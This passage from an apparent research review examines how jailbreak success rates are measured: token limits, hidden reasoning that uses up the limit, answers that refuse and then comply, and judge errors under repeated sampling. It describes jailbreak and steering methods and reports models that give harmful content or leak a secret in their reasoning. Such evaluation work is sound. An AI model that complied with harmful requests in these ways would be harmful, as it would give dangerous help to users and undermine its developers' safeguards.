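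The short limit may distort the results less in this experiment than it would in a jailbreak benchmark. Habibi and colleagues added a fixed refusal sentence to the start of the harmful training examples, so retraining strongly pushed the models to refuse immediately. They were also studying refusal rather than how harmful the answers were. They found that removing certain training examples improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. With this judge, that gain is evidence about whether answers to harmful and harmless requests begin in the right way, and weaker evidence about how they end.

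The same team also generated full answers to 11,000 prompts and labelled them as refusals or compliance. They used these labels to test an even shorter measure, the probability that the model begins with "I can't", which is only three tokens long. About 88% of the refusals began this way. Given one prompt that the model refused and one that it answered, the refused prompt had the higher probability about 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The opening therefore helps predict the outcome, but this measure often ranks prompts in the wrong order. A judge that reads the first 30 tokens would probably do better, since it has the words the model actually generated.

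Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, handled truncation differently. They altered the internal activity of three open models to suppress refusals, then used GPT-4o to sort the answers into refusals, full responses and non-responses (incoherent or evasive text). They told GPT-4o that a token limit might have cut off an answer. An answer that stopped mid-sentence still counted as a full response if the text before the cut was coherent and addressed the request in substance.

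This rule keeps the judge from treating every fragment as a failure, but it can't determine whether a fragment would have gone on to comply. Six people labelled a sample of about 750 answers using the same instructions as GPT-4o. They disagreed with it on 141, and in 95 of those cases one side chose "full response" and the other "non-response". Marbut and colleagues reviewed these disagreements and traced them to the token limit, which made it hard to tell whether an unfinished answer was about to comply or was avoiding the request.

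The disagreements had only a small effect on the overall ASR because they went both ways. GPT-4o counted 408 answers in the sample as successes (54.7%), and the human raters counted 383 (51.3%). Totals can be this close even when many individual answers are disputed, and the errors may not cancel out for a different model or jailbreak.

The same study also used a much shorter limit to choose among many possible alterations. The team generated 25 tokens for each of 25 harmful requests and kept the alteration with the highest ASR. They then tested it on 100 other requests, apparently with longer answers. For one type of alteration, the paper gives both the 25-token ASR and the final ASR for all nine combinations of model and system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a user's request). The final ASR was higher in eight of the nine, and the largest increase was from 28% to 72%.

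Different requests and small samples could explain some of these changes. However, picking the best of many candidates normally inflates the selection figure, so the final results should tend to be lower. Most of them rose instead, which suggests that the 25-token test missed a good deal of compliance. The only one that fell went from 56% to 28%, which could have happened because the selection figure was lucky or because answers began by complying and then broke down. In either case, 25 tokens may be too few for choosing between jailbreaks, since the candidate with the best openings may not have the best full answers.

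### When hidden reasoning uses up the limit

Many current models write out their reasoning before the answer. Products often hide this reasoning from the user, but its tokens may still count toward the generation limit. If the limit is 512 tokens and the reasoning would take 600, generation stops before the answer begins, and the tester's software stores an empty answer.

An empty response contains neither harmful content nor a refusal, so a content judge scores it as safe and phrase matching scores it as a successful jailbreak. Suppose a model would give harmful answers to 25 of 100 requests and plainly refuse the other 75, but its reasoning exceeds the token limit on 40 requests, including 10 of the 25, and leaves those answers blank. The ASR is then 15% with the content judge and 55% with phrase matching, which counts the 40 blanks as well as the 15 remaining harmful answers.

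A token limit can make reasoning look protective when it isn't. Some models let testers set how much the model reasons. With a fixed limit, a higher setting leaves more answers empty because the reasoning uses up the limit. The ASR measured by a content judge therefore falls, even if the extra reasoning has no effect on the model's decisions. The bias is larger if the model reasons longer about requests it ends up granting than about those it refuses at once. That seems plausible for borderline requests, but testers would have to measure it for each model.

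Testers can fix this by giving the answer its own token limit or by setting the combined limit well above the length of the longest reasoning. Model APIs usually report why generation stopped, so a tester can separate answers that ended normally from those that ran out of tokens. An answer that is empty because the tokens ran out belongs in the undecided group u in the formula above, not among the refusals.

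Marbut and colleagues avoided the problem incidentally. They made OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B skip its reasoning and start directly on the final answer because their selection method looked for refusal words at the very start of the output, where the reasoning would otherwise have been. Their results therefore describe a model that doesn't reason first, which may refuse more or less often than the version people normally use.

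Even then, reasoning sometimes appeared in the answers. After some alterations, the visible text went back and forth about the request, and GPT-4o often labelled the result a non-response. Under one type of alteration, 59% of GPT-OSS 20B's answers were non-responses, compared with none from the unaltered model. Leaked reasoning uses up tokens meant for the answer, so a separate limit for the hidden reasoning would not help.

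### The cost of letting answers finish

Beyer and colleagues argue that answers should be judged up to the end-of-turn token because users receive whole answers. A test with a 150-token limit measures what an attacker could learn from a product that stopped after about 110 words, and hardly any chatbot does that. Judging the full answer also removes truncation errors under both kinds of judge, so the tester doesn't need to know which kind of error is larger.

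The main argument against a higher token limit is the extra computation. Feng and colleagues' forecasting test used 1.59 million answers for every combination of model, jailbreak and judge, so every additional 100 tokens per answer adds 159 million tokens. The judge must also process the extra text, and a judge that is itself a large model may need more computation than the model under test.

The total number of tokens grows by a smaller factor than the limit, though, because answers that have already ended don't get longer. In the example of 100 answers, a limit of 150 produces at most 7,950 tokens. Raising the limit to 2,000 makes it about 13 times as high but affects only the 25 answers still running. Even if all of them ran to the new limit, the total would be 54,200 tokens, or about seven times as many. The increase would be much smaller for a model that refuses nearly everything.

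Testers who use a content judge can save more tokens by judging the answers at 150 tokens and continuing only the unfinished ones that aren't yet harmful. An answer that is already harmful will remain a success, so testers don't need to continue it if they only want to calculate the ASR. In the example, that settles 15 of the 25 unfinished answers. Continuing the other ten to 2,000 tokens brings the total to at most 26,450 tokens, less than half the total for continuing all 25, and gives the same number of successes. The method doesn't work with phrase matching, where a later refusal can reverse an early success, or with a judge that rates the quality of the complete answer.

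A short limit is good enough for some questions. Researchers who want to know whether a model opens with a refusal can stop generation after a few dozen tokens, provided they report the result as a refusal rate rather than a measure of harm. A short limit may also be acceptable for quick checks during training, where speed can justify a known bias, if the team periodically compares the results with those from full answers.

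Testers still need some limit, because a model can get stuck repeating a phrase, and at high temperatures it may produce gibberish without picking the end-of-turn token. A limit of several thousand tokens stops these runs while letting most ordinary answers finish. If 1% of answers reach the limit, truncation can have lowered the ASR measured by a content judge by at most one percentage point, but if 30% do, the tester needs to read some of them to find out whether they are loops or long sets of instructions.

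## Answers that refuse first and comply later, or the reverse

Some answers open with a refusal and later give the harmful content (refuse-then-comply), while others agree at first and then refuse without giving it (comply-then-refuse). A judge that relies too much on the opening will misclassify both kinds, even when it has the full text.

### Telling mixed answers from similar ones

Suppose a bakery's chatbot must keep the recipe for its bread secret, and a customer asks for it.

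| Kind of answer | Example | Success for the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse-then-comply | "I can't share our recipe. Mix 500 g of flour with 350 g of water, then..." | Yes |
| Comply-then-refuse | "Happy to help with the bread! But the recipe is a secret." | No |
| Compliance with a warning | "Ovens cause burns, so take care. Mix 500 g of flour with..." | Yes |
| Partial answer | "It contains flour, water, salt and yeast." | Depends on the judge |
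| Discussion | "Many bakeries guard their recipes, and here is why." | No |

An answer counts as a successful jailbreak if the customer ends up with the recipe. A warning isn't a refusal, because it withholds nothing. If the chatbot gives the full recipe and then says it should have kept it secret, the answer is still a success, because the customer already has the recipe.

Partial answers cause the most disagreement. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal if it stays on the harmful topic but leaves out the usable specifics. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) counts answers of the form "I cannot help, but here are general principles" as compliance only if the principles are concrete enough to advance the request. The term "partial compliance" also has two meanings. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), it means a deliberately vague answer that never mentions refusing. In *You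 Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it means an answer that delivers a recognizable part of what the user asked for, regardless of how the answer describes itself.

One of Li and colleagues' examples could be scored differently under these rules. A user asked the open model Zephyr 7B for a piece of malicious code. The model replied that it couldn't write code, then outlined the steps someone writing such a program might take. Li and colleagues labelled this non-compliance because the user had asked for code, which HarmBench's criteria also require. Under the *SomaliBench Eval* rule, the same answer would be compliance if the outline was concrete enough. Under StrongREJECT, the result would depend on whether the judge marked the answer as a refusal, which would set the score to zero.

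### Why the opening usually predicts the rest

In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that safety training is shallow. As *ShallowDefend* (2026) summarises the result, safety training changes a model's token probabilities almost only at the first few tokens of an answer. Even a model with no safety training will usually continue "I'm sorry, but I can't" with more refusal, so the opening words usually determine whether the model refuses or complies.

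*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. Training on an example answer makes each of its tokens more probable by raising the token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the original model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 2% and, once that word is there, gives the next one 95%, the increases are proportional to 0.98 and 0.05. Nearly all the training therefore affects the opening, and because the later probabilities barely change, the same thing happens at the next training step.

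Shallow training also does little to teach a model to stop once it has started complying, or to keep refusing once it has started refusing. Predictions based on the opening of an answer can therefore be wrong in either direction.

A model can start to comply and then refuse because it still has information about the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of answers. The model's internal state at the marker clearly distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, even deep into the text. The signal was much weaker at ordinary tokens, which may be why most answers that begin by complying keep complying.

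Developers can also train a model to refuse after it has begun to comply, as they did with the deeply aligned Llama 2 in the repeated-sampling experiments. Some of that model's successful defences are therefore answers of this kind.

### How often answers change course

Howard and colleagues found 31 comply-then-refuse answers (0.36%) among 8,512 refusals that seven open models gave under greedy decoding, mostly to harmful requests. Two Claude models examined the 766 refusals that the researchers' detector had let through in at least one run, and one of the researchers settled disagreements. Gemma 4 E2B produced 13 of the 31 answers, Gemma 4 E4B 11, Llama 3.1 8B six and Qwen 2.5 7B one. The other three models produced none.

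The withdrawal began after a median of 22 tokens, and within 64 tokens in all but one case. Typically the model offered to help with the general subject and then declined the actual request. In two of the 31 answers, it gave part of the requested content first. The researchers also sampled ten new answers to each of the 31 prompts at temperature 2. Of these 310 answers, 104 were coherent and didn't refuse, and 31 were harmful. Such prompts are much weaker than the average refused prompt, but no weaker than others whose refusals the detector had missed.

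The count of 31 leaves out any answer that complied past 128 tokens before refusing, because generation stopped there. It also doesn't cover jailbreaks that push a model to open by agreeing, where comply-then-refuse answers are probably far more common. The ASR shift in HarmBench's length experiment is indirect evidence of this, although some of the late refusal phrases that caused it may have followed harmful content.

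Zhang and colleagues report refuse-then-comply rates for one disguised jailbreak against models instructed to assess each request before answering. Of the answers that opened with a refusal, 0.38% were judged successful for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.17% for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.57% for Qwen 2.5 7B and none for Gemma 2 9B.

These tiny shares can still account for many of the successes on a well-defended model, because refusals far outnumber successes. About 9,630 of Qwen's 10,000 answers opened with a refusal, and 177 of the 10,000 succeeded. About 55 answers did both, which is 0.57% of the refusal openings but 31% of the successes. A judge that counted every answer with a refusal opening as a failed attack would cut Qwen's measured success rate from 1.77% to about 1.22%. For the two Llama models, the same mistake would remove less than 4% of the successes.

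Some of the 55 answers may not have been dangerous. The jailbreak gave Qwen a template to complete, and it often declined and then filled in the template anyway. When Zhang and colleagues graded more strictly, they found usable specifics in only a fifth of the Qwen answers counted as successful jailbreaks. The figures come from one jailbreak and one defence, so they can't be generalised to other attacks.

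### Refusals that don't sound like refusals

Many refusals contain no stock phrase and don't switch between refusing and complying. Howard and colleagues' detector, which relies on a list of refusal openings, missed 715 refusals produced with greedy decoding. Of these, 37% began by deflecting, for example with sympathy or a disclaimer, 26% began by objecting to the request, and 25% refused outright in words not on the list. Only 4% complied first and then refused.

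Stock refusal openings also become rarer as the temperature rises. The researchers sampled answers from Qwen 2.5 7B to harmful requests that it had refused under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, 72.5% of the answers opened with a listed refusal phrase, compared with 47.3% at temperature 2. A judge that counted every other answer as a success would report an ASR of 27.5% at temperature 1 and 52.7% at temperature 2. The panel of judge models found coherent non-refusals in only 4.3% and 6.2% of the answers, so most of the apparent rise would come from the judge's phrase list.

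Phrase lists also go out of date. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologized in at most 4%. A list built around "I'm sorry" would make the newer models look less safe. Other phrases, such as "I can't", still detect many refusals, but 22% to 34% of refusals by the Qwen 3 models contained no direct statement that the model wouldn't comply.

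A small check in *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) shows how large the error can be. Researchers labelled 50 answers by hand, and the reported accuracies imply that half were refusals. Phrase matching correctly classified all 25 compliant answers but only nine of the 25 refusals, which would give a compliance rate of 82% instead of 50%. A safety classifier made seven mistakes, but they nearly cancelled out, giving a rate of 52%.

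### HarmBench's test of judges

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether judges recognise answers that refuse and then comply. They prompted a chat model without safety training to begin each answer with a refusal and then exhibit the harmful behaviour anyway. Every answer in this set was a success, so a judge could score 100% by calling everything harmful. To guard against that, they included two other sets that should count as failures, one of random harmless paragraphs and one of harmful text about a behaviour other than the requested one.

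| Judge | Refuse-then-comply | Harmless paragraphs | Unrelated harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 45.2% | 28.2% | 35.2% |
| Llama Guard | 50.8% | 99.0% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 judge | 89.0% | 100.0% | 78.7% |
| HarmBench classifier | 95.68% | 98.0% | 93.4% |

The figures are the share of verdicts that were correct. Phrase matching judges a refuse-then-comply answer correctly only if its list lacks the refusal's wording, so its 45.2% is partly luck. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, rarely counted harmless text as a success but missed about half of the refuse-then-comply answers. The GPT-4 judge caught most of those answers but counted about a fifth of the unrelated harmful text as a success. Only the classifier that Mazeika and colleagues trained themselves did well on all three sets.

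Because the researchers constructed the answers, the test measures judge error and says nothing about how common such answers are. The effect on a benchmark is the product of the two:

successes lost = share of refuse-then-comply answers × share of them that the judge misses

In the Qwen case above, 0.55% of all answers refused and then complied. At the error rates in HarmBench's test, missing some of these answers would lower the ASR measured by phrase matching by 0.30 percentage points, about a sixth of the true rate of 1.77%. The HarmBench classifier's ASR would fall by 0.02 points. In the earlier example of 100 answers, ten of the 25 successes refused first and then complied, and Llama Guard would miss about five of those ten.

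### How much partial compliance matters

Li and colleagues' taxonomy classifies answers by what they provide. Labellers must read the entire answer and ignore whether it seems to refuse, because that appearance often doesn't match what the model provides. The researchers sent 200 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to 16 models, counting standard and reasoning modes separately. GPT-5.5 labelled the 3,200 answers after matching the human labels on 95 of 100 test cases.

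The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partially in 4%. In 77% they wrote an answer that did not comply, and in 2% a safety filter blocked the request. Total compliance ranged from 8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 38% for Qwen 3 32B with reasoning.

Counting partial compliance as success raises the overall ASR from 17% to 21%. The relative change is larger for models that usually refuse. GPT-5.3 complied fully with 15 requests and partially with nine, so its ASR rises from 7.5% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.6 complied fully with 20 and partially with three. GPT-5.3 looks safer if only full compliance counts, but Opus looks safer by one answer if partial compliance counts too. A gap of one answer is too small to establish which model is safer.

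The taxonomy can't show how often answers refuse first and then comply. Li and colleagues recorded the wording only of answers that did not comply, so their data don't distinguish a fully compliant answer that opened with "I can't" from one that opened with "Sure".

### When the reasoning and the final answer disagree

A reasoning model can refuse in its reasoning and comply in its final answer, or the reverse. *Chain of Risk* (2026) uses "Leak" for harmful reasoning followed by a refusal and "Escape" for harmless-looking reasoning followed by a harmful answer.

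The technical report for an open model, *K2-V2* (2025), describes a leak in a harmless setting. The model had to keep a password secret unless the user already knew it. While checking a user's guess, it sometimes wrote the real password in its reasoning, where anyone able to read the reasoning could see it, then gave a correct final answer that didn't reveal the password.

Three research teams labelled reasoning and answers separately. In the table below, *Beyond Safe Answers* (Yun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) covers the 7B model, *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) covers the 70B model, and *Think in Safety* (2025) covers the last two, which accept images as well as text. The tests used different requests, so the overall levels aren't comparable across papers.

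| Model | Both harmful | Only reasoning harmful | Only answer harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.1% | 25.2% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 63.3% | 17.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 48.2% | 4.6% | 30.4% |
| QVQ-Preview | 24.2% | 4.4% | 46.6% |

The 7B model's ASR is 53.4% if only final answers count and 78.6% if harmful reasoning also counts. Judging the reasoning alone can miss harmful answers. It would give QVQ-Preview an ASR of 28.6%, although 70.8% of its final answers were harmful. *Think in Safety* attributes such cases to models going straight to a harmful answer without thinking about the request in any depth.

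A tester also cannot safely infer the final answer from what the reasoning appears to decide. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied points where the reasoning text switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. They cut the reasoning off just before each switch and sampled 100 final answers. About 74% of the switches came when the outcome was already locked, meaning that at least 95% of the answers fell on one side. The apparent deliberation rarely changed the result. A simple classifier could predict refusal or compliance from the model's internal state before any visible reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, depending on the model.

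Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, give the reasoning a larger role. They generated five reasoning texts for each prompt and five answers from each text, and found that answers varied much less once the reasoning was fixed. For one prompt, reasoning that opened with "I'm trying to figure out" led to an average StrongREJECT score of 0.98, while "someone is asking me" led to 0.00. The two results are compatible, since the internal state predicts most outcomes but not all, and Yamaguchi and colleagues took that example from prompts chosen because different reasoning led to different outcomes. In that model, which was trained on a larger model's outputs, the first sentence of reasoning often affected the outcome in the way the first words of an answer do in an ordinary chat model.

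The main ASR should depend on the final answer, because every user receives it. A request should count as a success if the model refuses in its reasoning but then gives a harmful answer, and as a failure if the model plans to comply but the user sees only a refusal. Harmful reasoning should also count when an attacker can read it, as with an open model run on the attacker's own computer or a product that displays its reasoning. For these systems, a benchmark can also report the share of requests for which either the reasoning or the final answer contains the harmful content.

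The rate that includes reasoning is less reliable, because reasoning that leads to a refusal may still mention dangerous things. Yun and colleagues had five people label the reasoning and answers for 100 prompts, then compared six automatic judges with those labels. All six were less accurate on reasoning than on answers. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90% on answers to 85% on reasoning, and the HarmBench classifier's fell from 87% to 63%. GPT-4o was also the judge for the 25.2% in the table, so part of that figure may be reasoning that the human labellers would have called safe.

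## How judge errors grow with the number of answers

A judge makes a false positive when it calls a harmless answer harmful. If each request gets one answer, a few false positives raise the ASR by a few points. ASR@k counts a request as a success if the judge flags any of its k answers, so each extra answer is another chance for a false positive, and a small error rate can produce a large ASR.

### From 1% to 39%

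Suppose a prompt never leads to a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags each of its answers with probability f, independently of the others. By the formula for success within k attempts, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − f)^k

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers (f = 1%) would flag at least one of 50 answers for 39.5% of prompts that receive only harmless answers. This rises to 63.4% with 100 answers per prompt and almost 100% with 1,000. A model that never gave a harmful answer could therefore have an ASR@100 of 63%.

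Published judges often have false positive rates above 1% on difficult answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of answers to jailbreak prompts. JADES, the most accurate, splits a request into sub-questions and scores the answer on each. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks in one set and 3.9% in the other. JailbreakBench's judge wrongly flagged about 12% in the second set, based on its reported accuracy and precision. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found false positive rates of 10% to 22% for four open judges, but used only 50 harmless answers.

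At f = 3.9%, a judge would wrongly flag 86% of prompts that never draw a harmful answer within 50 independent answers. The false positive rate should be lower when plain harmful requests are sampled repeatedly, because most of the answers are stock refusals, which a good judge almost never flags, whereas Mu's second set contains no refusals. If 90% of the answers are stock refusals and the judge wrongly flags 4% of the rest, f is 0.4% overall, and 50 answers produce a false positive for 18% of the prompts.

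Judges also miss harmful answers, which lowers the measured ASR. Sampling more answers per prompt mostly corrects this, because a prompt that produces one harmful answer often produces others that the judge can catch. If a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the measured ASR for the mixed set of ten prompts from the earlier sections is 15.6% with one answer per prompt, slightly below the true 16.4%. With 50 answers per prompt, it is 82.9%, well above the true 74.5%.

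### Errors that fall on the same prompts

The 39.5% assumes independent errors. Answers to one request tend to resemble each other, though, and a judge that misreads the first may well misread the tenth. These three judges all wrongly flag 1% of harmless answers on average, but they flag very different shares of never-harmful prompts:

| Where the errors fall | 1 answer | 50 answers | 100 answers |
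|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often on every prompt | 1% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| On one prompt in ten, for 10% of its answers | 1% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| On one prompt in a hundred, for all its answers | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A validation test with one labelled answer per prompt can't distinguish these judges. The tester would need human labels for many answers to the same prompt.

In practice, judges' errors cluster on particular requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on answers to 100 HarmBench requests. The judges' accuracy varied greatly from request to request, and on several requests they agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong.

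Clustering keeps false positives from accumulating as fast as the formula predicts, but it also makes a second judge less useful as a check. If two judges each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers and their errors were independent, both would flag the same harmless answer only once in 10,000. Judges that tend to make the same mistakes will both flag a harmless answer much more often. In the same study, three of the judges were right on 51% to 59% of a balanced set of answers, but on only 17% to 30% of the answers that all the other judges got wrong.

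### Correcting for a known error rate

Let t be the share of harmful answers that the judge catches. With one answer per request, the measured ASR is

measured ASR = t × true ASR + f × (1 − true ASR)

and solving for the true ASR gives

true ASR = (measured ASR − f) ÷ (t − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978, together with a confidence interval. In the mixed-set example, the correction brings the measured 15.6% back to 16.4%.

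Applying the same formula to the measured ASR@50 of 82.9% gives 92.0%, which is even further from the true 74.5%. The formula fails here because t and f are error rates for single answers, and ASR@50 is measured over batches of 50. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer-transaction agents, warns against mixing levels this way.

For ASR@50, the tester needs to know how often the judge flags at least one answer in a batch of 50, both when none is harmful and when at least one is. Two judges with the same 1% error rate on single answers can differ in how often they flag harmless batches. Suppose the measured ASR@50 is 50% and the judge always flags a batch that contains a harmful answer. If it also flags 39.5% of harmless batches, the true ASR@50 is 17%. If its errors cluster and it flags only 10% of harmless batches, the true ASR@50 is 44%.

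The correction also becomes unstable when t is close to f, because it then divides by a number near zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). Even with a good judge, small ASRs are hard to correct. With t at 90% and a measured ASR of 2%, the true ASR is 1.1% if f is 1% and zero if f is 2%. A hundred labelled harmless answers are too few to distinguish those two values of f.

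A measured ASR near zero is not much better evidence if the judge misses most harm. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found this problem in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When asked to sort answers into four classes without further training, the models tended to label compliant answers as evasion.

### A hundred answers from Llama 2

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 AdvBench requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B and collected 100 answers to each. They used temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. These are the shares of requests with at least one success:

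| Judge | Success within 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Language model with the StrongREJECT rubric | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

In the study's main benchmark, which collected one answer per request, all three automatic judges had given this model an ASR of 0%.

The 100% success rate could occur even if no answer was harmful. If a phrase list misses 5% of a model's refusals, the chance that it misses at least one of 100 refusals is 99.4%. Nguyen and colleagues also found incoherent answers that contained words from the request, and phrase matching counts these as successes too.

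The rubric judge's 50% is harder to dismiss. If it had wrongly flagged 1% of answers independently, it would have reported about 63% for a model that never complied. Even if all 25 of its successes were false, its error rate would have been only 0.7% per answer. If the manual review correctly confirmed 21 of them and the other four were false, the error rate was about 0.15%. These calculations assume that the judge read every answer, which is uncertain because the paper also describes a separate scoring model choosing the best candidate. In that case, the rubric judge read only one answer per request, chosen because it looked risky.

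The manual review is the best evidence that sampling revealed real harm, but it is weak. One author decided by personal judgement what counted as a success, and the paper describes no formal labelling procedure. With only 50 requests, chance alone gives the success rate a 95% interval from about 29% to 56%. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesise that the extra successes come from harmful behaviour that training had only made less likely, but they don't rule out incoherent text that got past the judge.

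Repeated sampling probably exposed real harm in this model on between a quarter and a half of the requests. More than half of the apparent rise from 0% to 100% disappears on inspection. The rest seems unlikely to be an artefact too, because the reviewer would have had to mistake useless text for harmful answers on about 20 separate requests.

### Human checks of flagged answers

In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer's team ran a more formal check. Two people graded 400 answers that StrongREJECT had flagged. They agreed with the judge on 59% of the flagged greedy answers and on 54% of the answers that were the only flagged one in their batch. These percentages are the judge's precision, and at first sight they suggest that the high ASRs after 50 answers should fall by almost half.

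The team's corrected figures fall much less. Under the main jailbreak method, Gemma 3 1B's ASR@50 drops from 73% to 70%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 65% to 62%. Most successful requests had several flagged answers, and the correction estimates the probability that at least one of them is truly harmful. If each flagged answer has an independent 54% chance of being harmful, five of them will include a harmful one 98% of the time. But if all five share the feature that misled the judge, the chance stays near 54%. The correction doesn't appear to account for that possibility, so it probably lowers the success rates too little.

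The single-answer corrections are also inconsistent with the paper's stated precision of 59%. Multiplying Llama 3.1's ASR@1 of 32% by 59% gives 19%, but the paper reports 25%. That figure and the other corrected values imply a precision of nearly 80%, so either the stated precision or the table must be wrong.

Schwinn and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Beyer's, had people label 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, and the labellers judged 1,437 (22%) harmful. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but it also notes that answers became rarer as the harm rating rose, which fits the counts. The team then multiplied each method's ASR by the judge's precision. On Gemma 3 1B, this moved Best-of-N from the highest ASR to the lowest among the methods compared.

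Multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision assumes that a request with ten flagged answers is no more likely to be a real success than a request with one, which is the opposite of what the correction in Beyer's study assumes. For Gemma's ASR@50 of 73%, a precision of 54% would give 39%, compared with the published 70%. The true value is probably between the two, but finding it would require labeling all the flagged answers to each request. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first, which helps to the extent that the judge's errors are independent.

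The study found that judges do little better than chance, but it tested them only on answers that one judge had already flagged as successful jailbreaks. This left out the plain refusals that other judges recognise easily, so a judge could be almost perfect on ordinary refusals and still score near 50% on this set. The flagged answers are still the ones that matter for ASR@k, because a single one decides the outcome for its request.

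### Judging the same answer ten times

A judge that samples its verdicts can label the same text differently across runs. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis and colleagues applied all-of-k consistency to repeated verdicts to study this effect. They tested four jailbreak methods on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of Llama Guard 3 as judges.

Going from one verdict to ten lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of method, model and judge tested. The judge's temperature had a larger effect. At temperature 0, the ASR was the same for one verdict and for ten. Raising the temperature to 1.0 lowered it by 15 to 54 points. The largest drop, from 86% to 32% with ten verdicts, was for Crescendo, a method that works towards the harmful request over several turns.

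Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict inflates the ASR by 12 to 24 points. That doesn't follow, because requiring more verdicts to agree can only lower the count, whether or not the answers are harmful. If a judge recognises a plainly harmful answer 95% of the time, the probability that it does so ten times in a row is only 60%. Requiring all ten verdicts to agree therefore removes some false positives but adds many false negatives.

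A little judge noise is enough to produce a fall as large as Crescendo's. If the judge at temperature 1.0 had labelled each of the answers behind the 86% "harmful" 91% of the time, the all-of-ten count would be about 32%. The ASR from a single verdict would have been about 78%, eight points lower than at temperature 0. The paper's introduction describes the 54 points as inflation of the single-verdict ASR, but the reported result is a fall in the all-of-ten count.

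A majority vote over the ten verdicts would reduce the noise without pushing the count in one direction. Setting the temperature to 0 also removes most of the noise, although *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found that three of 11 judges still changed 3.1% to 5.7% of their verdicts between runs at that setting. Neither remedy makes the judge more accurate, and a judge that misreads an answer every time still passes the all-of-ten test.

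The flat results at judge temperature 0 also mean that the ten verdicts almost certainly concerned one stored answer, since fresh answers from the model would have made some prompts fail even with a perfectly consistent judge. The 12 to 24 points therefore measure how consistent the judge is, not how reliably a jailbreak prompt works. A separate experiment comes closer to measuring prompt reliability. Accepting a prompt only after ten successes in a row, rather than after one, raised its later all-of-ten ASR by 12 to 30 points. Prompts accepted after one success are evidently less reliable, though part of the gain may come from selecting answers that the judge nearly always scores the same way.

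The sample was small. Monteuuis and colleagues mention a ten-prompt evaluation set when they explain the spread between random seeds, but they base the confidence intervals in their appendix on 1,000 prompts. The larger figure is hard to reconcile with a subset of JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful requests. Ten prompts with five seeds each make 50 runs, so rates of 86% and 32% would be 43 and 16 runs. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but ten prompts are too few to predict its size on another benchmark.

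Monteuuis and colleagues also advise that the tested model's temperature "need not be reported", because it moved the ASR by at most 18 points and in no consistent direction. Yet they do require disclosure for shifts of 12 to 24 points, and shifts in both directions still make two papers hard to compare. The advice also conflicts with the earlier results for Best-of-N and for 1,000 answers to plain requests, where the tested model's temperature changed the ASR considerably for some models. At most, the finding supports leaving out the temperature when a test takes one answer per strong jailbreak prompt and only the ranking of methods matters. Elsewhere in the paper, they call reporting the temperature good practice and criticise other papers for omitting it.

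### Two judges on the same five million answers

Two judges can disagree even if each is perfectly consistent. Beyer and colleagues had two of the most widely used judges, the HarmBench classifier and a small model fine-tuned for StrongREJECT, score the same 5,269,564 greedy answers. The answers came from ten attack methods, 25 models and 300 HarmBench requests. A request counted as a success if the judge marked any answer produced during the attack as harmful, so false positives could accumulate here too.

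StrongREJECT consistently gave the lower ASR, as its stricter definition of success would suggest. The gap between the judges varied, reaching 25 percentage points for some attack methods and 24 for some models. It differed widely even among four models derived from Mistral 7B. Because the gap varies, a developer could make a model look safer relative to its rivals by switching judges.

The comparison had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was closer to the truth. Some of the gap may reflect the judges' different definitions of success rather than error. In a smaller example from the same paper, Beyer and colleagues used human verdicts to re-examine a published comparison of two older models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 313 harmful requests. According to an automatic judge, o1 resisted 87.5% of the attacks and Claude 78.9%, a highly significant difference.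 Human verdicts put the figures at 92% and 90%, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of o1's apparent lead came from the judge making more false positives on Claude's answers than on o1's.

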